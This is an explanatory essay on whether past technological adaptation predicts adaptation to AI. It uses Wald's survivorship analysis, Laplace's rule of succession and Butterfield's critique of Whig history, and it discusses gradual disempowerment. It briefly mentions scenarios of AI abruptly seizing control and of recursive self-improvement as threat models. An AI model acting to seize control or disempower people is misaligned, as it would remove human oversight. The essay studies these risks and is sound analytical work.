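# Survivorship bias and Whig history in arguments from past technological adaptation

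## What the argument from past adaptation claims

The argument from past adaptation is that because societies adjusted to earlier technologies, they will probably adjust to artificial intelligence. People who make this argument often cite printing, which upset churches and governments; steam and electricity, which transformed work; and nuclear weapons, which gave a few states the means to destroy all the others. In their view, institutions adjusted each time and life went on, mostly for the better. Each of these episodes was a transition, meaning a period in which a society takes up, or has to face, a technology that changes its economy, its warfare or its communication.

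The argument is widely used. Schlott (2026) states it most briefly in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, arguing that technology has made lives better, so history is a helpful guide to AI. The political scientist John Mueller (2026) makes a longer case from war in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, which reviews a century of failed warnings. After the First World War, a British prime minister expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation, and in 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau thought a nuclear world war was coming and that nothing could prevent it. The Cold War ended with hardly a shot fired, and Mueller largely agrees with a *New York Times* editorial that "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to."

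The record of past adaptation does not reassure everyone. In the newspaper column *AI race needs human judgment and restraint*, Dobie (2026) credits arms control and the fear of mutual destruction with managing the nuclear threat, but adds "So far." Dobie argues that people should listen to warnings about AI because earlier warnings helped societies cope.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

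1. Earlier technologies, such as printing, steam power, electricity and nuclear weapons, put societies under severe strain, and many people at the time expected ruin.
2. Societies adapted to those technologies.
3. What happened in those cases is a fair guide to what will happen with AI.

Conclusion: societies will probably adapt to AI.

The conclusion is only probable, so a single counterexample does not refute it. Most of the dispute is about premise 3, the step from past cases to AI. This premise assumes that the cases people remember are a fair sample of all the societies that went through such transitions, and that AI resembles the earlier technologies in whatever made adaptation possible. Either assumption could be false even if the other is true. A historian who suspects that the failures have been forgotten will reject the first. Someone who thinks AI is a different kind of thing can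 accept every historical claim in the argument and still reject the conclusion.

The best-known defence of the claim that AI resembles past technologies is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean "minor". They oppose treating AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent. If they are right, AI belongs in the same category as electricity and how societies dealt with electricity is relevant evidence, but the comparison fails if AI turns out to be more like a new species.

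In forecasting, a reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case, and the base rate is the share of those past cases that had that outcome. An insurer estimating how likely a young driver is to crash looks up what share of drivers that age crashed last year. The drivers of that age are the reference class, and the share who crashed is the base rate.

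The insurer's base rate is easier to estimate because there are many young drivers, they are fairly alike, and the files cover those who crashed as well as those who did not. Technological transitions are few and differ enormously from one another, so the base rate depends heavily on which ones go into the class. Grouping AI with electricity and steam gives a reassuring base rate, while grouping it with the times a society met a far more capable rival gives a much worse one. Whichever class one picks, the failures may be missing from the historical record.

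### Survivorship bias and Wald's aircraft

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole population from only the members that remain visible after some selection. The standard illustration comes from the Second World War. Around 1943, Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, wrote a series of memoranda about damaged aircraft. He wanted to estimate how likely a plane was to go down when enemy fire hit it, and how much that depended on where the hit landed, but the only planes anyone could inspect were those that had returned.

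The Center for Naval Analyses reprinted the memoranda decades later as a single report, *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980). In it, Wald shows why the damage to returning planes is not enough to determine which areas are vulnerable. If planes have two areas and every hole in the returning planes is in the first, enemy fire may never reach the second, or every plane hit there may have crashed. The returning planes would look the same in either case.

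So Wald brought in the number of planes that had set out and the share of all hits expected on each part of the plane, both of which came from outside the sample. One can work out the expected share of hits from the spread of the guns or by firing dummy bullets.

The calculation then has two stages. The first finds *q*, the chance that a plane survives a single hit. Wald assumes that enemy fire accounts for every loss and, in the simplest version, that each hit is as dangerous as the last. A plane with two hits then gets home with probability *q*², a plane with three hits with probability *q*³, and so on. Write *a*₀ for the share of all planes sent out that returned without a hit, *a*₁ for the share that returned with one hit, *a*₂ for the share with two. Dividing *a*₂ by *q*² gives the share of planes that took two hits in total, including the ones that crashed. Add up these corrected shares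 and they must equal the share of planes that took any hits at all:

*a*₁/*q* + *a*₂/*q*² + *a*₃/*q*³ + … = 1 − *a*₀

The only unknown is *q*. In one of Wald's examples, which uses invented numbers, 400 planes set out and 359 return. Of those, 240 have no hits and the rest have 202 hits in total. Solving the equation gives *q* = 0.85, so a hit somewhere on the plane brings it down 15% of the time.

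In the second stage, Wald calculates the chance of surviving a hit to each part of the plane. He divides the part's share of the hits on returning planes by its expected share of all hits, then multiplies by *q*. In this example, the expected share is the part's share of the plane's surface. Engines make up 26.9% of the surface but have only 19.3% of the hits on returning planes, so the chance of surviving an engine hit is 0.85 × 0.193/0.269, or about 0.61.

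| Part | Share of surface | Share of hits on returning planes | Chance that one hit downs the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 27% | 19% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 35% | 39% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Other parts | 23% | 27% | 2% |

The planes that came home had few holes in their engines because many of the planes hit there never returned. A hit on the fuselage rarely brings a plane down. Someone who simply counted holes would wrongly put the armour on the fuselage, because it has twice as many as the engines (78 against 39).

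Popular accounts dramatize this. In Plus' *maths minute selection and survivorship bias*, analysts find most of the damage on the wings and tail and conclude that these need reinforcing, until Wald spots the error. The mathematician Bill Casselman looked for evidence, and his *The Legend of Abraham Wald* describes eight highly technical memoranda, only one of them mainly about the parts of the plane, and two vague mentions of the work in a memoir by Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis. The story may still be true, but neither source records a confrontation with the generals, and nobody knows whether Wald ever sketched a bomber covered in dots. Casselman adds in a postscript that Wallis did write elsewhere that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits on returning planes, which supports the story's account of the mistake.

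Casselman also says that Wald made no recommendations to the military, which is slightly too strong. In the last memorandum, Wald extends the method to different kinds of gun and remarks that the results could guide the placing of armour. His invented data there illustrate the point even more clearly than the table does. A 20-millimetre cannon shell in the engine is the deadliest kind of hit, destroying the plane more than half the time, but it accounts for only 7 of the 399 hits on the planes that returned.

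The same thing can happen with societies. Suppose that forty states face a new kind of weapon. Twenty adapt and twenty do not survive, but later writers remember eighteen of the states that adapted and only two of those that did not survive. The remembered cases then give a base rate of adaptation of 90%, when the true figure is 50%. Wald's method can correct for the missing planes because an air force knows how many it sent out, but nobody has a comparable list for technological transitions. Wald's two-area puzzle also applies to societies. If no surviving society bears the marks of a certain kind of shock, that kind of shock may be rare, or societies may not survive it. Even a complete list would not be enough if the history were told with a slant. The historian Herbert Butterfield made this complaint in 1931 against "Whig history", which tells history as progress towards the present.

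### Gradual disempowerment

People most often cite past adaptation in reply to the worry about gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) contrasts this with the more familiar scenario in which AI systems seize control abruptly. In the gradual scenario, companies replace workers because machines are cheaper, officials hand over decisions because machines decide better, and people spend more of their time with things that machines have written or made. Those who hold out lose to competitors who adopt AI. At the end, institutions still function, perhaps very efficiently, but they no longer depend on people and have little reason to serve them, and by then people may be unable to reverse the process. People disagree about how serious the danger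 is, as the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours acknowledges in its own profile, *Gradual disempowerment*.

History seems to bear more on this worry than on a sudden takeover, because machines have displaced workers many times and most people ended up richer. Kulveit and colleagues raise this objection and answer that institutions served people in the past because they depended on people's participation.

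The Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička uses the historical record differently. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only the feedback that makes matters worse. In these accounts, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas in the history of technology people have interpreted inventions, organised around them and fought over them. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

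Jedlička's argument is more careful than the one in the numbered list, and its conclusion is weaker. He treats the historical analogies mainly as a source of ideas and thinks major social conflict over AI is a real possibility. If that is right, the record gives grounds to expect resistance, but not to assume that it will succeed, since plenty of past resistance has failed.

### What counts as having adapted

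The word "adapted" in the second premise can refer to at least three different outcomes. The state may survive, keeping its independence and continuing to govern. The welfare of ordinary people may recover, with their incomes, health and security returning at least to their levels before the transition. And ordinary people may keep political power, meaning some way to make their rulers take account of them, whether by voting, striking, or refusing to pay taxes or to fight.

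A state can adapt successfully to new technology while many of its people fare badly. The Soviet Union industrialised rapidly in the 1930s and became strong enough to defeat a German invasion. To pay for the factories, the state took grain and land from the peasants, a great many of whom starved, and it abolished the village communes through which they had run their own affairs. A historian of states would call this a successful adaptation, but few of the peasants would have agreed.

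Much of the disagreement over past adaptation comes from confusing these outcomes. Mueller's evidence, the peaceful end of the Cold War, is mainly about whether states survive. Schlott is talking about whether lives improve. Gradual disempowerment is above all a claim about political power. A good record on the other two outcomes does not rebut it, because people can stay rich for some time after they lose political power.

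The record on political power is also by far the shortest. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with David Duvenaud, who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit, observes that ordinary people had almost no control over their governments for most of history, and that liberal democracy arose only around the time of the Industrial Revolution. Printing and gunpowder can therefore test whether states survive, but they provide very little evidence about whether ordinary people keep power, because in most of the societies that encountered them ordinary people had almost none to lose. Nearly all the useful cases for that question date from the last two and a half centuries, so a base rate drawn from them rests on far fewer transitions than the usual list includes.

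## The case for optimism from past transitions

Optimists defend the argument from past adaptation in three main ways. The simplest defence is that there have been many transitions and none ended civilisation. A more ambitious one proposes a mechanism that gives societies time to adjust, usually people's slow adoption of new technology. And some optimists think that competition between states rewards the ones that treat their people well. If the record of past cases is incomplete, this weakens the first defence most.

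### Counting transitions

*History suggests the AI backlash will fail*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, argues almost entirely by counting cases in which resistance to a technology failed. In the early 1470s Filippo de Strata, a Venetian monk and scribe, complained to the Doge that printers were flooding the market with indecent books and ruining honest copyists. The Doge ignored him. Critics of newspapers, radio and television also failed, and in the 1810s the British government sent about 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites, textile workers who smashed the machines that were replacing them. Very few groups of workers have permanently kept a technology out.

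This is a count of technologies that spread, though, and a technology can spread through a society that copes with it badly. Transformer acknowledges that British wages and living standards stagnated for decades while profits rose. To support the argument from past adaptation, optimists have to count societies that adapted successfully. They usually use a very low standard for this, asking only whether civilisation survived.

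In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to turn such a count into a probability. According to his rule of succession, if something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it will happen next time is

(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

Ten successes in ten give 11/12, or about 92%.

The answer is below 100% because ten successes in a row are not very surprising even when failure is possible. If each transition had a 90% chance of going well, a run of ten would still happen about a third of the time. Laplace's method considers every possible value of the underlying chance *p*, from 0 to 1, and starts by treating them all as equally likely. After ten successes, each value of *p* gets a weight of *p*¹⁰, which is how probable it made that run. The weighted average of *p* is then

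∫*p*¹¹ d*p* / ∫*p*¹⁰ d*p* = (1/12)/(1/11) = 11/12

with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

A one-in-twelve chance of losing civilisation is not very reassuring, and the same method gives only an 11/21, or 52%, chance of getting through ten more transitions. An optimist could fairly object that the formula, with no past cases to go on, gives an unknown technology even odds of ending civilisation, and that a more hopeful starting assumption would produce a more hopeful estimate.

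The remaining assumptions mostly help the optimist. They are that every transition, including AI, has the same chance of going well, and that one outcome doesn't affect the next. Transformer itself concedes that AI may be different, partly because the professionals AI threatens are more numerous and far better connected than the Luddites were. The answer also depends on how one divides history into transitions. Counting three large ones gives a 4/5 chance that the next goes well, while counting a hundred smaller ones gives 101/102.

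Most importantly, cases have to be counted regardless of how they turned out, because the rule doesn't correct for missing ones. In the example of the forty states, it gives 19/22, or 86%, when applied to the twenty that later writers remember, and 50% when applied to all forty.

Laplace's own example was the sunrise. He took history to go back 5,000 years and put the odds of a sunrise the next day at 1,826,214 to one. He added that the odds were far better for anyone who understood what causes the cycle of days and seasons. Similarly, optimists who want more than a count of past successful transitions look for what caused them to succeed.

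### Why diffusion takes time

The best-developed mechanism comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They divide the path from laboratory to society into stages and argue that something slows each one. They define invention as developing new AI methods and innovation as developing products that use those methods. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption grows. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank divide diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, and list the obstacles at each point.

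| Stage | Example from AI | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | A code editor with AI built in | A method that does well in tests may still be too unreliable for a product |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Users need to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Firms have to reorganise, and laws and norms have to change |

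The need for safety is the most obvious thing that slows AI down. In a few hours of playing against itself, the program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving brought in better data, but it took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads can kill people and developers had to limit how far they expanded each round of testing. In medicine, the software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

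Even where lives are not at stake, organisations take a long time to change. Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electrification of factories, which they take from the economic historian Paul David. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners who just swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little. The gains came once they redesigned the whole building around the production line, and they then had to hire and train people differently. Devine (1983) calls the switch from steam to electric drive perhaps the fastest and most complete energy transition of all, yet it took 45 years from the first electric motor in a factory for motors to supply about 78% of the power driving American machinery.

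Later work suggests that diffusion is fairly regular. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (2026) covers 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and finds that nearly all spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. Forecasts made when a technology had reached only 5% of its eventual spread were typically right to within a factor of two, even decades ahead. But the sample includes only mature technologies, so it leaves out those that never caught on. An S-curve can also take eight years or eighty, so the regularity alone does not guarantee that AI will spread slowly.

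Slow diffusion matters to optimists because it leaves time to act. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) emphasises that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it. Regulators, employers or courts can step in at many points between development and deployment. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in US share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far.

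According to the description of The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), a podcast interview with Narayanan, he and Kapoor believe past technologies give us "a road map" for AI. The road map is limited, since they think nobody can predict AI's social effects three to five years from now, even if the technology stops improving. They mainly use history as a guide to how to respond, which is to build institutions that can absorb surprises.

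In a follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that attackers can do damage with AI without waiting for it to diffuse, because they do not have to reorganise a company first. To address misuse, they therefore rely on a separate argument about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability and how well society prepares its defences.

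They have also become more guarded about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. In the 2025 guide they held that their thesis would survive even this, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, defended the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity of this kind makes AI's future effects very different from those of the past. He still thought that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. A few months later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, wrote that adapting to advanced AI will take "dramatic institutional change". They regard existing institutions as a source of stability but think those institutions need serious reform.

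That is a weaker claim than saying societies will probably adapt, because people can waste the time they have to do so. This matters especially for gradual disempowerment, where slow diffusion might only mean that people give up control in small steps over forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge, with more and more jobs consisting of controlling AI. If they are wrong, the delay helps only if people see where they are heading and can agree to stop.

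In a September 2025 article, *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, traces AI's basic ideas back almost a century, to Alan Turing's work on algorithms in the 1930s and the mathematics of neural networks in the 1940s. According to ITIF, the main changes since then are the supply of data and cheap computing power. Societies managed the dangers of earlier technologies by gradually improving their rules and practices, so ITIF expects them to manage AI in much the same way.

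But old ideas can still have sudden effects. ITIF itself says that AI became so useful only when the missing data and computing power arrived. It also claims that two centuries of great technological advances have not led to widespread job losses or societal instability. This is roughly right about jobs in the long run, but the claim about instability is hard to reconcile with European history between 1848 and 1945, when railways, newspapers and machine guns contributed to revolutions and wars.

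### Accumulated knowledge

The economic historian Joel Mokyr gives a different reason to expect more of modern societies than of earlier ones. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), he distinguishes knowing how to do something from knowing why it works. For most of history, people had many useful techniques but very little idea why they worked. Nicolas Appert, a French confectioner, learned to preserve food by heating it in sealed containers half a century before Louis Pasteur showed that microbes make food spoil. Techniques that nobody understands are hard to improve, or to fix when conditions change, so bursts of invention tended not to last.

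In Mokyr's account, Europeans built up explanations along with techniques from the eighteenth century onwards. Scientific societies, journals and encyclopaedias made both much easier to find. Better explanations led to better techniques, which gave scientists new instruments and puzzles, and this time growth kept going.

If Mokyr is right, the failures of earlier societies are a poor guide to the present. People in a medieval city hit by plague knew nothing about bacteria, whereas a modern government can have a new virus sequenced within weeks. This optimism does not require that earlier societies always adapted successfully, since Mokyr's theory explains why they stalled.

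Mokyr's theory has limits. It explains how societies became good at producing things, which bears on welfare much more than on political power. It also fits AI awkwardly, because engineers can build a large neural network without being able to explain in much detail how it arrives at its answers, which puts them closer to Appert than to Pasteur.

### Competition between institutions

Other optimists base their case on competition between states. They argue that as an economy comes to depend on skill, rulers gain by treating people well. Free workers produce more than serfs, open debate improves ideas, and fair courts encourage people to invest and invent. Soldiers fight harder for a country in which they have a stake. States with liberal institutions therefore become richer and stronger, and their rivals copy them, often after a defeat. Russia freed its serfs in 1861, five years after losing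 the Crimean War. Kemal Atatürk's reforms in Turkey followed the collapse of the Ottoman Empire, and Meiji Japan reformed under Western pressure.

This is the institutional selection argument. If it is sound, the decline of slavery and serfdom over the last two centuries had a systematic cause that will keep pushing states in the same direction. The argument can also explain many of the exceptions. Rulers who get their revenue from oil or minerals have less need of an educated and willing population, and many such countries are authoritarian.

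Critics object that people decide which causes were liberal after the outcome is known. Many American progressives supported Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, and many supported eugenics, the attempt to improve the population by controlling who had children. Both causes lost, yet hardly anyone remembers them as defeats for liberalism. If people leave out every failed cause in this way, liberalism will always appear to have won.

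A defender can reply by fixing the list in advance, for example as freedom from forced labour, secure property, independent courts, a free press and elected government. The claim that these spread is then testable, but it is true of only some of them. Legal slavery and serfdom have disappeared almost everywhere. Elected government has advanced and retreated, and between the world wars dictators replaced parliaments across much of Europe. China became rich and powerful with markets and mass education but without competitive elections, so defenders can claim only that it adopted part of the package.

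The standard examples follow much the same pattern. Russia remained an autocracy after it freed the serfs, and Atatürk ruled through a single party. Some defenders also cite perestroika, Mikhail Gorbachev's reform programme in the Soviet Union, as a liberal reform prompted by Western success. But the Soviet state collapsed, then much of its industry did too, and Russia did not become a lasting liberal democracy. Competition also does not reliably eliminate illiberal policies. Sweden sterilised people under laws with eugenic origins until the 1970s, when it was already one of the richest countries in the world.

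Competition seems to favour whatever makes a state strong at the time. Liberal institutions often do, which is good evidence about state survival and fairly good evidence about welfare. But competition protects people's political power only while rulers need them, and some defenders of the argument admit that AI could end that need.

Optimists point to Norway and Canada, which have kept their liberal institutions despite great resource wealth. These cases are encouraging because they suggest that established rights can outlast some of the reasons rulers had for granting them. But oil replaces only part of a government's need for its people, and Norway still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse and serve in its army.

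Selection also depends on some societies failing. States learned that serfdom was a weakness partly because states with serfs lost wars, so an optimist who relies on this argument cannot also claim that past societies generally coped.

### Why the survivors may be the right sample

Optimists can accept that many societies failed and still have a good answer to the survivorship objection. AI will arrive in societies that survived earlier crises, not in a random sample of all societies that ever existed. These survivors have inherited institutions and agreements that came out of those crises, such as public health services, central banks and arms-control treaties. The record of past survivors may therefore be the right evidence for predicting how today's societies will adapt to AI. Similarly, an insurer setting a premium for someone who has driven for thirty years looks at the accidents of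 other experienced drivers and ignores those of teenagers who crashed in their first month.

This argument works only if past crises made these societies sturdier, or showed that they were already sturdy rather than just lucky. In Wald's simplest model, a plane that has survived two hits is no more likely to survive the next one than a plane that has never been hit. Unlike planes, societies can learn, but they learn mostly about dangers they have already met.

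The count relies heavily on this answer, because without it the missing cases could change the result completely. Institutional selection relies on it less because it predicts failures, though it still depends on a pattern across many states. The argument from slow diffusion depends least on counting cases. Whether firms need years to reorganise around a new technology doesn't depend on how many societies historians have forgotten, and researchers can check it by watching how firms adopt AI.

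## Whig history and the history of technology

Leaving out the societies that failed makes the record look too good. Historians can also mislead by how they tell the story of the societies that survived. Herbert Butterfield, a young Cambridge historian, wrote the classic attack on this habit.

### Butterfield's argument

The Whigs were the English party that sided with Parliament against the Crown, and many historians who shared their outlook told English history as the steady growth of liberty. In *The Whig Interpretation of History*, Butterfield (1931) used their name for a much wider habit of mind, which he thought any historian could fall into. He noted that some men who opposed votes for women to the end saw the opponents of the Great Reform Bill, which widened the vote in 1832, only as corrupt defenders of their own profits.

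Butterfield's main example is the Reformation, the revolt against the Pope that Martin Luther began in 1517, which split western Christianity into Catholics and Protestants. In the popular version, Protestants fought for freedom of conscience, Catholics fought for authority, and freedom eventually won. He explains how honest historians can arrive at this story.

Whig historians start from the present. They see that people now enjoy religious liberty, for example, and ask whom to thank for it. In asking this, they divide the people of the sixteenth century into those who helped and those who got in the way before looking at any records. Butterfield would rather ask why people in that century were so ready to persecute one another.

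All historians have to leave things out, and whig historians keep whatever led to the present. They include Luther's early remarks about freedom but omit his anger at how worldly the Church had become and his retreat from those remarks once he saw where they led. Butterfield objected that this kind of short history tells a different story from the long one. He also thought that history tends to become more whiggish the more historians abridge it. This is a problem for the argument from past adaptation, which often gives each technology a single sentence.

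The historian is left with a sequence of events running from Luther through the Whigs to modern liberty, forgets that he arranged it himself, and mistakes it for a line of causation. Butterfield compares this to trying to work out how much of the price of a suit bought in 1930 is due to the weavers and how much to whoever invented the spinning jenny or the steam engine. He also tests the Whig historians' habit of crediting Calvinism, the strict branch of Protestantism, with modern liberty by looking at Geneva and New England, where Calvinists were in power. The results there hardly supported the claim. The Puritans of seventeenth-century England did serve liberty, in Butterfield's view, because they spent so long as a minority opposed to the government.

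In the Whig story of the Reformation, Catholics are the losers and appear only as an obstacle to religious liberty, so the story cannot explain what they contributed to it. In Butterfield's account, religious liberty grew out of the conflict between Catholics and Protestants, though Luther and his enemies would both have hated it. Each side wanted a single church for the whole of society and neither could get rid of the other, so people had to find some way of living together.

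Societies may have adjusted to factories partly because workers went on strike and reformers campaigned for safety laws. If so, someone who cites the good outcome as a reason to ignore similar protests and campaigns today leaves out part of what caused it.

### Progress talk and lost alternatives

The history of technology invites Whig history more than most subjects do, because machines so obviously improve. The economist Robert Heilbroner wrote that the technical conquest of nature follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". On this view, a society can advance quickly or slowly but cannot choose another path, and critics can only delay it. John Staudenmaier, a Jesuit historian of technology, attacked this idea in *Technology's Storytellers* (1985), a study of nearly 300 articles from the field's main journal, *Technology and Culture*. He argued that every design reflects the values,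 interests, and often the stupidity of the people who chose it.

One of his examples is a 1983 advertisement by the American manufacturer United Technologies, reproduced on *The Whig Interpretation of History*, a web page named after Butterfield's book. The advertisement describes technology as ethically neutral, a mere tool. It claims that some people, disoriented by the pace of change, would like to turn back the clock, but that "longing for the primitive is utter folly." It does not distinguish these people from those who like technology in general but object to one design because a better one, such as a safer loom or a cleaner power station, is available.

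The lost alternatives are hard to see afterwards because the winning design shapes people's idea of what the technology is. The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker proposed a remedy from the study of science, David Bloor's symmetry principle, which says that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs in the same way. *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984) gives the example of X-rays, which exist, and N-rays, which French physicists reported in 1903 and which do not exist. The physicists who believed in each kind of ray thought they had evidence, and both groups had pride and ambitions. Bloor's principle requires the historian to look for both kinds of cause in both cases, rather than explaining belief in X-rays by the evidence and belief in N-rays by wishful thinking and national pride.

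Under this rule, historians of technology cannot explain a design's success by saying that it worked. Pinch and Bijker's test case is the bicycle. In the 1870s the usual model was the high-wheeler, or penny-farthing. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a larger wheel carried the rider further with each turn. Riders at the time did not see it as a dangerous mistake that was bound to give way to the modern bicycle, though it looks like one today. In an 1879 handbook, quoted in The Open University's teaching material, Charles Pratt wrote that the bicycle had reached its "present state of perfection". In the same year the English engineer Harry Lawson designed a low bicycle with a chain driving the back wheel. It sold badly, although it now looks like the obvious ancestor of the modern machine.

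Pinch and Bijker ask what the high-wheeler meant to different groups. Athletic young men liked its speed, difficulty and danger, while women and older men considered it unsafe, so whether it worked depended on who was riding. Over the next two decades, manufacturers tried many ways of making bicycles safer, including high-wheelers with the saddle further back and one with the small wheel in front. Later accounts tend to omit these designs or treat them as curiosities, which makes the path to the modern bicycle look much straighter than it was.

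The air-filled tyre took an especially indirect route to acceptance. John Boyd Dunlop introduced it in 1888 to cure vibration, which did not bother sporting cyclists, and many people found the tyre ugly and impractical. Sporting cyclists adopted it for speed after racers began to win on it, and its success helped persuade riders who had looked down on the low-wheeled bicycle to accept it. By 1898 nearly everyone took it for granted that a bicycle had low wheels of similar size, a chain driving the back wheel, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres.

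The symmetry principle offers a useful test of the argument from past adaptation. If someone credits flexible institutions for a society's success with steam power, the same explanation should account for the societies that did badly. "They adapted because they were adaptable" fails the test, since the only evidence of adaptability is the outcome.

But symmetry can be taken too far. Cyclists had to decide that speed mattered, but once they had, social negotiation could not have made solid rubber tyres win, because air tyres were faster. The approach can also make every group look equally powerful. A later critique, *The Social Construction of Technology*, argues that the approach's followers have paid little attention to structural influences, and uses political economy to account for them. Manufacturers presumably gave more weight to the opinions of groups whose members could afford a bicycle.

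### Technologies in use

The British historian David Edgerton thinks that even critical historians spend too much time on inventions. In *The Shock of the Old* (2006) he proposes writing the history of technologies in use. A history of inventions covers each technology when it first appears and then moves on to the next, so it leaves out the period when most people use it. Steam power, for example, mattered far more in 1900 than in 1800, and Hitler's army invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 with more than 600,000 horses as well as tanks and aircraft.

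Edgerton's discussion of the V-2, the German rocket of the Second World War, shows how much our view of a technology depends on which history we read. Histories of spaceflight present the V-2 as the start of the development that led to the Moon landings. In a history of its use, it was a very expensive weapon that did little for the German war effort, and more people died making it, many of them slave labourers, than died in its attacks. Both accounts can be accurate, but a reader who knows only the first will misunderstand how the rocket affected people during the war.

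Edgerton also warns against treating wide use as proof of importance. To judge what a technology contributed, one has to ask what people would have used without it, and often they had a decent alternative. In *Counterfactual History and the History of Technology*, Schatzberg (2014) considers this kind of counterfactual reasoning essential to the field and a way to guard against Whig history. Someone who has to say what else could have happened will find it harder to treat the actual path as the only possible one.

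The usual list of printing, steam, electricity and nuclear weapons consists of inventions. People adapt to a technology as they use it, at different times in different places, so adaptation rarely has a clear date. American factories were slow to reorganise around electricity, and hundreds of millions of people still have none at home. "Society adapted to electricity" summarises many separate histories, some of them unfinished. But Edgerton's evidence also supports the optimists. If old technologies persist this long, Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to expect AI to leave much of life unchanged for years.

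### Critics of the critique

Butterfield's book has had many critics. In *What Is History?* (1961), the historian E. H. Carr joked that Butterfield had denounced the Whig interpretation for some 130 pages without naming a single Whig who was a historian, though Butterfield's introduction does mention one, Henry Hallam. David Cannadine, in a biography of the Whig historian G. M. Trevelyan, called the book "slight, confused, repetitive and superficial", but he also thought that Whig history was extremely biased.

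Carr's more serious charge concerned a book Butterfield published in 1944, during the war, which praised the Whig interpretation for its good influence on English politics. Carr took this as proof that historians reflect the society they live in. Butterfield answered that he had written the passages long before. In *Whigs and Stories*, Jardine (2003) finds little real contradiction, because Butterfield was praising the story's effect on English politics and still thought it poor history. Similarly, the story that societies always adapt may be useful for keeping people calm and willing to compromise without being a good basis for a forecast.

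Jardine also corrects a common misreading of Butterfield, who often questioned whether humanity had made moral progress but never whether technology, science or constitutions had progressed. Butterfield rejected the idea that this progress followed a straight line. As the conservative writer Gottfried points out, his own account has a happy ending, in which Whigs and Tories together produce constitutional government without intending to. Butterfield divides the credit more fairly but still starts from a liberty that was achieved. Adding more people to the English story is not enough, because the account also needs to include countries where the same kind of religious conflict ended in expulsion or massacre.

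Other critics defend hindsight. Jardine argues that a complete ban on using present knowledge would paralyse historians, who could no longer diagnose the diseases of the dead or explain any change by how it turned out. Historians also need to know whether a society adapted to steam before they can study how it did so.

In *When is Historiography Whiggish?*, the biologist Mayr (1990) wanted to reserve the label "whiggish" for historians who use hindsight to judge people in the past unfairly. By this standard, it is whiggish to blame the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck for believing that animals inherit traits their parents acquired, because everyone else believed it too and nobody seriously challenged it until 1883. But Mayr saw nothing wrong with historians choosing which ideas to cover. A historian tracing the origins of modern evolutionary theory has to leave out most of what biologists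 once thought, and Mayr challenged his opponents to name one case in which neglecting a dead end had led to a misinterpretation.

This is a good defence of the kind of history Mayr wrote, but it applies poorly to the argument from past adaptation. Mayr himself thought Butterfield was wrong to extend the Whig label from politics to science, because scientists build on what their predecessors learned, whereas one government's aims may directly oppose those of the last. How a society handles a new technology is mostly politics, so his reason for exempting science mostly doesn't extend to it. Estimating how often societies adapt successfully also requires counting the failures, while a historian explaining where an idea came from can skip the dead ends.

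Chang (2020), in *Presentist History for Pluralist Science*, goes further than Mayr and argues that all history is present-centred, because historians live in the present, choose questions that matter to them and write for living readers. His slogan is "Like funerals, history-writing is for the living." Whig history is one variety, which also assumes that the present is better than the past. Chang thinks even this variety can be useful. A plaque in Leeds calls the eighteenth-century minister Joseph Priestley the discoverer of oxygen. Priestley thought he had found "dephlogisticated air", a term from a theory chemists later abandoned, so the plaque describes his work in modern terms. But it also helps visitors remember that he made the gas before Antoine Lavoisier, who won the argument and usually gets the credit.

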